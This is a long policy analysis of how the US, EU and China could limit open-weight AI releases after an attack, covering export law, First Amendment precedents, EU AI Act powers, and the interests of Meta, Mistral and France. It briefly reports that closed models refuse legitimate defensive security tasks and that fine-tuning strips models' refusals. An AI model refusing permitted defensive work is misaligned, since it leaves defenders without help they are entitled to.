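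The president could end the exemption in a day, because no statute created it. A developer could still refuse to take part or publish after a bad result. The government might then respond as it did in the Fable case. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The export order came after that refusal. Officials could make the same request of Meta, backed by the threat of a similar order, and Meta might well agree to wait even if its lawyers expected to win in court.

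Informal pressure of this kind is quick, but a company can't know in advance what would satisfy the officials. The Fable order gave Anthropic no published test to pass. Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders two days before the letter arrived, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He had also asked for protection against political favouritism.

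### Options against Chinese developers

An "is informed" letter is little use against Z.AI or Moonshot, which train and publish their models in China. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models and the Treasury threatened sanctions. The US government's three main options would all do more to punish the developer than to control its weights.

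The Commerce Department could put a developer on the Entity List. American companies would then need a licence to send it controlled products, which could cut off its supply of chips and software. Many American companies would probably stop using its models as a precaution. But the listing wouldn't prohibit downloading them, because it governs exports to the developer and downloading a free file isn't an export.

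**Sanctions** go further, letting the Treasury freeze a foreign company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it. That would end payments to Moonshot for its online service or a commercial licence. But the sanctions law has its own exception, the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from restricting trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Moonshot's American users could argue that published weights qualify. The June lawsuit makes a similar argument about Fable and its answers.

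The Commerce Department can also **block foreign technology from entering the American market**. A 2019 executive order lets it prohibit deals involving information technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used that authority to ban new sales of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program. Harvard Law Review considers the order a poor basis for the Fable directive because it was meant for imports. That makes it better suited to Chinese models. A ban could bind the cloud companies that host GLM-5.3 and the businesses that build products on it.

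The 2019 order relies on the same emergency statute as sanctions, so the Berman Amendment applies here too. In 2020 President Trump tried to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok under emergency powers, and two federal judges blocked him, partly because the app carried informational materials, which the amendment exempts. In 2024 Congress passed a statute requiring TikTok's owner to sell the app or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Courts might likewise block a quick emergency order banning Chinese weights but uphold a later statute.

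### Are weights speech?

If model weights are speech, a law requiring a license to release them would be a prior restraint, which is a restriction that stops publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment.

If model weights are protected speech, much would depend on which test a court applied. Lawfare's guide to AI disclosure laws explains that under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass because it requires only a substantial interest and a law that fits it reasonably well. Preventing mass deaths would meet the interest requirement of either test, so the argument would be about fit. A court might ask whether a limit prevents deaths when anyone can download a similar Chinese model.

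The nearest precedents are about encryption. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon. When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a program he had written, the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999. The panel held that programmers use source code (the human-readable form of a program) to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadlines and too little review by courts.

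This case settled less than its common summary, "code is speech", suggests. The panel said it was not ruling on all software. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the decision, the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the case ended without a final ruling on appeal. Other judges have accepted that code is speech and still allowed limits on it. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

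Weights are harder to defend as expression than Bernstein's program because nobody writes them by hand or reads them to learn what someone else thinks. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they mainly serve as instructions for machines. An article in Lawfare adds that a limit on transmitting dangerous weights concerns their function, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code.

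On the other side, a second Lawfare article argues that language models are themselves close to pure speech, because developers make them out of human expression to model it. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny to restrictions on them. In a June post quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, AI policy writer Dean Ball called for lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression.

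The legal scholar Peter Salib takes a position between these. He argues that a model's answers are nobody's speech, since neither the developer nor the user thought of them or endorsed them. But the First Amendment gives some protection, though weaker, to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, and a model could count as such a tool. For weights in general, this seems the most plausible of the three views. The function argument is stronger when the government can point to a specific ability, such as writing working exploits, than when a rule covers every model above a certain size, including those used mostly for writing letters and tutoring children.

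Foreign developers have less protection. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Their American users do, and the Court has recognised a right to receive foreign publications since 1965. If the US government banned GLM-5.3, the likely plaintiff would therefore be an American company or researcher.

#### What happened with gun files

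In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted files for printing a plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the group to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. The group sued in 2015. The following year an appeals court cited national security in leaving the restriction in place while the case continued, and did not decide whether the files were speech. The Trump administration settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication. Several states sued to block publication, and in 2020 the government moved the files into the Commerce Department's rules, with the exception that is still in force.

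The government kept its restriction in force for years without winning the constitutional argument, which suggests that a government could delay a release. But copies of the files remained easy to find online throughout, so there is less reason to expect such a restriction to prevent access.

In 1979, a federal judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. It is one of very few cases in which an American court has stopped a publication in advance on national-security grounds. Six months later a newspaper published much the same information, and the government dropped its case. A judge might stop Meta from publishing a model after an attack, but if Moonshot then published an equally capable one, the order would be much harder to defend.

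#### Licensing with protections

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, so Congress should build First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide. In 1965, the Supreme Court set out such protections in a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The board had to decide quickly, a court had to be able to review a refusal promptly, and the government had to prove that the refusal was justified. Later cases added that officials need clear standards.

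A licensing law for model weights might set a measurable threshold, such as success at specified hacking tasks after hostile fine-tuning. The regulator would have perhaps 60 days to test a model. If it refused a licence, it would have to go to court and show that the model crossed the threshold.

These protections would have drawbacks. A court deadline might force testers to stop their hostile fine-tuning early. The burden of proof matters even more for biology, where there is little evidence of models giving attackers real help. A regulator that had to prove the danger might lose cases about models that really were dangerous. The protections still seem worth including, because a law without them could fail entirely at the first challenge.

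The Fable letter had none of these features. It was secret, and BIS published no standard and no quick appeal procedure. Courts have usually deferred to the government on export decisions, as Cremean notes, and the 2018 Act exempts those decisions from most ordinary judicial review, though courts can still hear constitutional claims. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) believes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In a 2024 ruling that matters for any agency, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Judges may therefore accept BIS's judgment that a model is dangerous and still reject its claim that the law lets it act.

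### What Washington could do within weeks

After an attack, BIS could send letters to American developers within a day requiring a licence to export the weights of unreleased frontier models. It could then replace the letters with a general rule that puts weights above some threshold on the control list. The rule would also add a third exception to the exclusion for published software, so that posting those weights online would need a licence. BIS issued the 2025 rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers comments, and it could issue another within weeks.

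That would be a real licensing system, created without Congress, and it is the most powerful thing the US government could do quickly. It would have several weak points besides the First Amendment:

- The 2018 Act tells the government to consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would actually limit the technology's spread. Capable Chinese open models make all of these harder to answer.
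- Export law concerns foreigners. A developer could still give the weights to American citizens, and one of them would only have to leak a copy.
- A later administration could remove the rule as quickly as the Trump administration removed the last one.

The State Department might add a separate control after a biological attack. Its arms-export rules cover technical information about biological weapons, and an article in Lawfare argues that even an informal conversation with a foreigner about how a model could help weaponise anthrax might need government authorisation. But the rules exclude public information, and it is far from clear that they could cover a general-purpose model merely because some of its answers concern weapons.

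Congress would have to pass a law to license domestic as well as foreign distribution, or to create duties for hosting sites that don't depend on emergency powers. It would also need to fund a regulator that can test models and refuse to license them. Of the proposals before Congress in early December, the MONITOR Act comes closer to this than the SAFE AI or FRONTIER texts, because it would require approval before release. The remote access bill that the House passed in January wouldn't help with open weights, because someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need remote access to it. All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

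### The EU's exemption for open models, and where it ends

The EU already has a general law on AI models, the AI Act. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Ordinary developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of their training data.

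Open models are exempt from the first two duties, the documentation and the information for businesses. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information on the model's structure and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines disqualify licences that set different terms for users above a certain size. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify because it has separate terms for large businesses, and Llama's licence has a similar clause.

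The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", roughly one that is among the most capable and could do serious harm across the EU. Lawmakers accepted that openness makes a model easier to inspect, but did not think this was enough to exempt a dangerous one. The developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though this last duty makes little sense for weights that anyone can download.

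The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American rule of 2025. A common estimate of training operations is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. It is well over the line.

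DeepSeek V3, released later that year, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold, although the model was at least as capable as Meta's. A regulator that relied on the presumption alone would therefore have missed DeepSeek V3 while covering Meta's model. The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as test results and the number of users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a model that deserves attention. Developers of models above the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that their model is safe.

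### Article 93

Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request under Article 93 of the Act that a developer restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. American agencies lack this power. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, the maximum would be around $6 billion. A small Chinese laboratory with no European business could ignore the fine, but it would risk losing access to the European market.

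The Commission could probably use this power within weeks. It can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, and Article 93 lets it begin with a formal dialogue in which the developer offers binding commitments. The Act sets no minimum period for any of these steps. A careful Commission would still do its own evaluation first, because a developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

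A withdrawal order from the Commission would not remove existing copies either. Article 93 is also addressed to developers, so it gives the Commission no direct way to make Hugging Face take down an altered version that an anonymous user has uploaded. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer only after using more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

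The power would be most useful before the weights are public, but the Act is less clear about that period. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. Companies plan their training runs in advance, so the Commission could hear about a model long before release. But the developer doesn't have to wait for a response before releasing the model, and it could argue that the Commission has no authority over a model that isn't yet on the market.

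That argument is weaker when a developer releases a model in stages. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own service in July, it planned to publish the weights within eleven days. If Moonshot offered the service to Europeans, the model was already on the EU market during that time. Had its powers been in force, the Commission could then in principle have asked Moonshot to keep the weights private, but it would have had to act very quickly, because the two weeks developers have for notification are longer than those eleven days.

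The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, and there appears to be no public case of it using Article 93 against any model by early December. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 mainly sought to delay rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and did not change Article 93 or the rules for open models. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties under the Act, which makes older open models harder to act against.

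### What Europe could do within weeks

After an attack, the European Commission could designate the model as posing a systemic risk, ask its developer to withdraw it, and ask other developers to restrict similar models they already offer in Europe. A developer that cares about the European market would probably comply.

Individual EU countries may also be able to block a release. The EU's export rules for dual-use products let a member state require permission to export unlisted items on grounds of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, and they count making software available online to people outside the EU as an export. In principle, France could use these rules to stop Mistral from publishing a model worldwide. But the EU's common control list excludes software already in the public domain, so France would face much the same argument as BIS about the moment of publication.

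The EU would have to amend the AI Act, with the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, to make every developer get approval before publishing weights or to make hosting sites remove altered copies. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The EU can legislate much faster in an emergency. In 2021 it passed the law creating its COVID vaccination certificate in about three months, but most member states wanted that law because it would let people travel again.

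## What would Meta, Mistral and the French government lose?

Meta, Mistral and the French government would probably all oppose a strict limit on open-weight releases, but each would lose something different. Meta makes almost all its money from advertising and has already kept its best models private when that suited it. Mistral sells customers a model that nobody can switch off, so a limit would damage its main selling point. France is relying on Mistral to make it less dependent on American technology, though a French ministry needs its own copy of a model more than it needs the model to be public.

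### Meta's retreat from open weights, and its return

Meta released the weights of every Llama generation to the public from Llama 2 in 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in 2024 that giving Llama away cost Meta little revenue because its business didn't rely on selling access to models (Fortune, 2025). He also wanted to avoid depending on a rival's AI in the way that Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones.

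By mid-2025 Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing in a post quoted in Inside Telecom's *Meta’s AI Ambitions Collide the Open-Source Dream* that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The company then built a new family of models, Muse. It declined to release the weights of the main one, Muse Spark, citing safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. In August 2026 it changed course again, publishing a small Muse model and promising a version of the large one.

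| Meta's models | Released | Are the weights public? | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Officially for approved researchers only, but leaked | Research use |
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 | July 2023 to April 2025 | Yes | Meta's own licence, with separate terms for the largest companies |
| Muse Spark, as Meta runs it | 2026 | No | Access through Meta |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Yes | Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use |
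| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Yes | Meta's own licence, with limited commercial terms |

*Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can run it together. An order to cloud companies would therefore not stop owners of those machines from using it.

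Meta's Muse Spark Open is still well behind the best open models, at least at programming. Mistral reports that it scored 6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models complete programming tasks by typing commands, compared with 40% for GLM-5.3. Mistral competes with Meta and chose which results to show, but the gap is large. If a regulator set its threshold just above today's best Chinese open models, Meta could probably still release its current models.

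### Has Meta's interest in fighting a limit shrunk?

Meta's financial interest in open weights has probably shrunk since 2024. It now keeps a more capable line of models for its own assistant and went months without publishing Muse Spark. Meta also seems likely to retire Llama, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. A ban on future open releases would not stop Meta from putting AI into Facebook, WhatsApp or its glasses.

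Meta would lose influence over outside developers, which matters more when its models aren't the best. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Openness also gives Meta a reason to ask Washington for help, because it can present itself as the American alternative to Chinese models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year.

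In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg warns that delaying American model releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. His objection applies to closed models as well as open weights. A government review of every frontier model could delay the assistant in Meta's own apps, so it might hurt Meta more than a rule that only stopped it from publishing weights.

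He does propose that developers share checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model partway through training, with the government so that officials can find and fix weaknesses in important systems before the release. This would also alert the Commerce Department, which might otherwise not hear about a planned release in time to act. But a regulator would still need to test the final version, because later training can add a great deal of hacking ability, as it did with GLM-5.3.

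Meta already has internal rules that a law could build on. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta rates a model's danger before adding safeguards and publishes a "preparedness report" for each frontier release. It also promises to update the report promptly when circumstances change its assessment of the risk, such as a closed model becoming open. But when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, it had released only a model card with detailed results and said that the full evaluation report would follow soon. Nobody could recall the weights by the time outsiders could read that report. A law could require Meta to publish the report before the weights, and Meta would lose little by waiting a few weeks.

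Zuckerberg says Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release meets them. He would like other companies to do something similar. But he controls a majority of Meta's voting shares, so directors who blocked an important release could lose their seats, a risk a regulator would not face.

An attack might soften his position. He writes, in discussing biological and chemical weapons, that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. A mass-casualty attack carried out with a model's help would be one. Meta would probably then accept mandatory testing with a published standard and a short deadline. It would be much more likely to fight a licence that officials could delay indefinitely, or a ban based only on model size.

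### How Mistral makes money from open models

Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and the company released its first open-weight model, Mistral 7B, that September. It did not release the weights of its first Mistral Large in 2024 or of Mistral Medium 3 in 2025. Since then it has released the weights of more of its best models, including Large 3 in December 2025 and Large 4, its largest so far, in October 2026.

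Open-weight models aren't always free to use. Mistral released Large 3 under the permissive Apache licence, but The Stack's *Mistral's latest open-weights coding model has a new license with revenue limits* reports that only companies with a monthly revenue below $20 million can use Mistral's programming model Devstral 2 for free. A large bank could download the model but would need to pay Mistral to use it lawfully.

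Free models also bring in paying customers. Sacra, a research firm, says some developers start with Mistral's open models and then move to its online service or an annual contract. Companies can also pay to run Mistral's products on their own machines. Mistral can charge for this use without monitoring it directly because its terms provide for audits and, where a subscription has a usage limit, quarterly usage reports.

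Some customers pay mainly for independence. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan (2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*) that "business continuity" is the top request from finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries. They worry that someone could cut off their access to a closed model, as happened in June with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Large 4 needs expensive hardware, but a large company can afford it. A compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's high-end chips, about half of a standard AI server (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

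Open weights give the same independence to people whom governments want to cut off. rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds*, a guide for users in Iran, points out that published weights depend on "no country list at all". By publishing weights, Mistral can promise a German bank that nobody will ever take its model away, but it necessarily makes the same promise to everyone else.

A limit on publishing weights would leave part of Mistral's business intact. It could still deliver a model privately to a bank, which could run it on a machine disconnected from the internet and keep using it whatever happened to Mistral. But Mistral would lose the developers who try a model before their employers buy anything. Its customers would also find it harder to switch to another company for hosting or support, since no other company would have the weights.

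Private copies can leak as well. In January 2024 an unknown user posted a Mistral model online, and Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. If a limit pushed Mistral to deliver its models privately, the company would have to require much better security from its customers, or the weights might become public anyway.

### How close is Large 4 to a threshold?

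Large 4 is probably near the EU's threshold for systemic risk and well below the American threshold of 2025, both of which depend on the amount of computing used in training. Mistral says that it used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training took roughly two months, or about 5.2 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the sixteen-bit precision common in training. Large training runs often achieve around a third of the maximum speed, which gives

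$$3{,}800 \times (5.2 \times 10^{6}) \times (2.5 \times 10^{15}) \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{25}$$

The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the American rule applied above 10²⁶. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the chips ran at a fifth of their maximum speed, Large 4 would be almost exactly at the EU threshold. If Mistral used eight-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, the total could be around 3 × 10²⁵. Reaching the American threshold would have required eight-bit arithmetic at full speed for the whole two months, which no real training run achieves.

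A threshold based on hacking ability might apply to Large 4 sooner, but the scores Mistral advertises aren't enough to tell. Stock called it the best open-weight model on cyber, but Mistral's own chart shows it scoring 51% on the Cyber Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%.

That index measures how well a model finds flaws in software, proves that they are real and repairs them. GLM-5.3 scores only 36% on it, despite being one of the best open models at building exploits, so a regulator worried about attacks would have to test exploit-building directly. Mistral measured a refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious hacking requests, the highest among the open models it compared. Fine-tuning could probably remove most of those refusals, so the regulator should also give Mistral little credit for these safeguards.

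The timing of a test would matter too. Large 4 scored 28% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 when Mistral opened a preview on 6 October, and 41% when it published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training. Tests of the preview would have measured a weaker model than the one people downloaded. Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, well above Large 4's score, but Mistral expects further gains and plans larger models.

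Mistral already does something close to a staged release. During the preview, it let security companies, vetted partners and state authorities test a version with looser restrictions and stronger hacking abilities. It could probably accept a law requiring a few weeks of such tests if they covered the final weights. A six-month wait would hurt it much more, because a Chinese competitor could publish a better model in the meantime. A permanent ban on open releases above Large 4's level would be even worse, because Mistral could not release its next flagship openly.

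### The French government's stake

France started defending Mistral when the company was seven months old. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and that the law regulate uses of AI instead of the models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was by then an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and he warned that the draft law could kill the company.

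The three governments got only part of what they wanted. In December, negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models, which were lighter for most open models and stricter for the most capable models. A few days later, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented. France maintained its objections until February 2024, when it joined the other member states in approving the text.

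Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and released Mistral Large as a closed model. Some members of the European Parliament were angry because they had heard Mistral described as an independent European alternative to American companies. In hindsight, France seems to have been defending a French company more than the principle of open weights.

The French government's ties to Mistral have since grown closer. Before hosting an international AI summit in February 2025, Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, took part in the September 2025 funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. The government is also replacing Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French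 video service for its staff by 2027.

France has also kept pressing for lighter regulation. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, Macron and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for a one-year delay to the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses.

The American order of June 2026 greatly strengthened the French case for independence. For nearly three weeks, no foreign customer could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A French hospital or ministry that relied on either would have had to stop work or find a replacement because of a dispute between an American company and its own government.

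But the June order is a stronger reason for France to have its own models than for Mistral to publish them. The French army can run Mistral's models on its own computers whether or not Mistral publishes them. If a limit allowed private delivery to vetted customers, the state would keep most of the protection it wants. France's independence is already incomplete, since Mistral trained Large 4 on American chips.

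Public weights would still give France some things that private copies can't:

- French universities and small companies can use a public model without negotiating a contract.
- If Mistral failed or a foreign company bought it, anyone could continue to develop the published models.
- Other countries are more likely to build on a French model if Paris can't take it away from them.

France could probably accept a staged release in which its own experts did some of the testing. It already has a national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, formed in early 2025 by linking existing public bodies. The institute has no power to block a model. France would find it much harder to accept a rule that gave Washington a veto over Mistral, or a threshold that stopped Mistral while leaving Chinese models in circulation.

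An attack in France could change these calculations, particularly if the attackers had used a Mistral model. The government would then have to answer to the victims while owning part of the company. Macron's term ends in May 2027, and his successor might care less about protecting a company closely associated with him.

### The industry's letter

On 24 July 2026 technology companies published a joint letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories on the first day. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Meta and Mistral both signed, although the letter is about American leadership and Mistral is French.

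Google and OpenAI, which earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, held back at first and then joined, but Anthropic did not join. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Anthropic's absence led critics, including David Sacks, to accuse it of using safety as an excuse to protect its business.

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. They also say that competition lowers costs and that customers gain control over their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Amodei agrees with much of this economic case. The signatories also ask policymakers not to treat all distillation as theft, which would help companies that train their models on the outputs of other companies' models.

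The letter's signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They object to prohibition and to "premature restrictions", and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". After an attack with an open-weight model, a government could reply that the attack had demonstrated the harm. The letter leaves room for a testing law at that point, although many signatories would surely still oppose one.

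I doubt that such a broad coalition would hold together after an attack. Nvidia profits when more people run models on its chips, and Amazon and Microsoft profit from hosting those models. OpenAI could accept a licensing rule for open weights far more easily than Mistral could, because the rule would leave OpenAI's business intact and weaken one source of cheap competition.

The Business Software Alliance's appeal of 2 December shows a narrower interest. Dille reports that the group sees open weights as benefiting companies across many industries. Most business software companies use models rather than publish frontier ones, so a ban on using existing models would hurt them immediately. A limit only on future releases would hurt them much less, at least until today's models became outdated.

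### Do open weights help defenders more than attackers?

The signatories also claim that openness can make people safer. They say defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and more people can find and fix weaknesses when models are open. Zuckerberg goes further in his August essay, arguing that all computer systems would become safer if everyone had a superhuman security expert. Anthropic's chief executive thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and wants tests before each release to settle the question.

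Good evidence shows that open models help defenders against hacking. Hugging Face turned to one in July after closed models refused to analyse its attack records. Mistral reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score close to zero on a test of reproducing and repairing real flaws, because they refuse the tasks. Mistral has an interest in making this point, but a refusal can delay a defender during an attack.

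Special access to closed models could remove part of this advantage, but small organisations would probably get it last, and they often have no security team to request it.

Zuckerberg's prediction depends on defenders using the tools they have. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England, where many computers still lacked the fix. A model can help find a flaw and write the fix, but someone must then install it on every machine without breaking anything, because an attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been updated.

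He also argues that defenders will get more out of the same models because they will have more computing power. TIME describes an earlier version of this argument, in which governments and large companies use their greater resources to hold back less sophisticated attackers. That may work for Google, but a town hospital has to protect hundreds of machines on a small budget, while a gang can concentrate its computing power on whichever hospital looks weakest.

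The comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers can fix it, and most users will install the new version to stay safe. But attackers who use an open-weight model can keep the old version. Defenders could also use a closed model to check open-source software for flaws, so securing that software doesn't require an open model.

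The signatories have a better point about safeguards. Researchers needed access to weights to discover that fine-tuning removes refusals and to test possible remedies. But much of that research used models with only a few billion weights, so it doesn't show that researchers need the weights of every new frontier model.

Zuckerberg's essay contains a reason to delay some releases, despite his dislike of delay. He writes that defenders must always have greater power and resources than attackers, and that the government may need "some period of advantage" with advanced systems. A staged release would provide such a period by letting defenders use a new model for a few months to find and repair flaws before anyone could download it. For hacking, this seems a better compromise than immediate publication or a permanent ban, although it would help less if a comparable model were already public.

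The risk of biological attacks supports Amodei's side of the argument. Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. This is weak reassurance because some groups have had the motive but lacked the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed. It turned to the nerve gas sarin, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A model that corrected the cult's mistakes might have made the biological attacks deadly.

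Defenders would gain from a better biology model too, but much of their work takes time even after a design is ready. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Regulators did not authorise the first vaccines tested in large trials until December, and many countries waited much longer for supplies. Zuckerberg's proposals to control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of treatments would help whether or not models were open. Until those defences exist, a few months of early access would help vaccine makers far less than people repairing software.

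## Would China restrict its own open-weight developers?

Beijing could probably block a Chinese developer's release faster than Washington or Brussels could block an American or French one. So far it has let the releases continue. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher who studies Chinese technology policy, notes that the government could have blocked DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 "through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not see any of them as an unacceptable risk. In October 2026 the government proposed bringing open releases into its export licensing system, but developers would get the licence automatically. After an attack, officials could stop granting it automatically for the most capable models.

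### What the developers gain

Publishing weights helps Chinese developers cope with a shortage of chips. A company with few chips has trouble serving its users while it trains its next model, but if it publishes its current model's weights, cloud companies elsewhere can serve many of those users on their own machines. Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. It also puts AI spending in 2025 at $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology companies and less than $40 billion for their Chinese rivals.

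The developer earns nothing from users it sends to outside cloud companies unless it charges those companies. Moonshot and Alibaba have both asked outside hosts to share their revenue.

Open weights also help with customers who distrust Chinese companies. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, its product director, said that DeepSeek's success with R1 changed the leadership's mind, because it showed that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its own paid service. Li added that Z.AI had to be open to enter the American market, since "people just don't accept your API", the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers. An American bank that won't send its data to Z.AI can run the company's GLM-5.3 model on the bank's own machines.

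At July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues heard that text models and general assistants earned little in China, so demand from those foreign customers was driving the developers' growth (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). DeepSeek is a special case because it is partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. Its valuation depends on its reputation as a national champion and on expected state support. It intends to keep publishing weights. Webster adds that the attention DeepSeek received in 2025 showed other start-ups how an open release could attract investors and staff.

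Alibaba has less need to publish because it runs a huge cloud business. It has published the weights of most of its Qwen models, but it sold Qwen 3 Max and the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. Chinese media described a dispute inside the company in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to publish everything and managers cared more about revenue. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its "Max" models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed.

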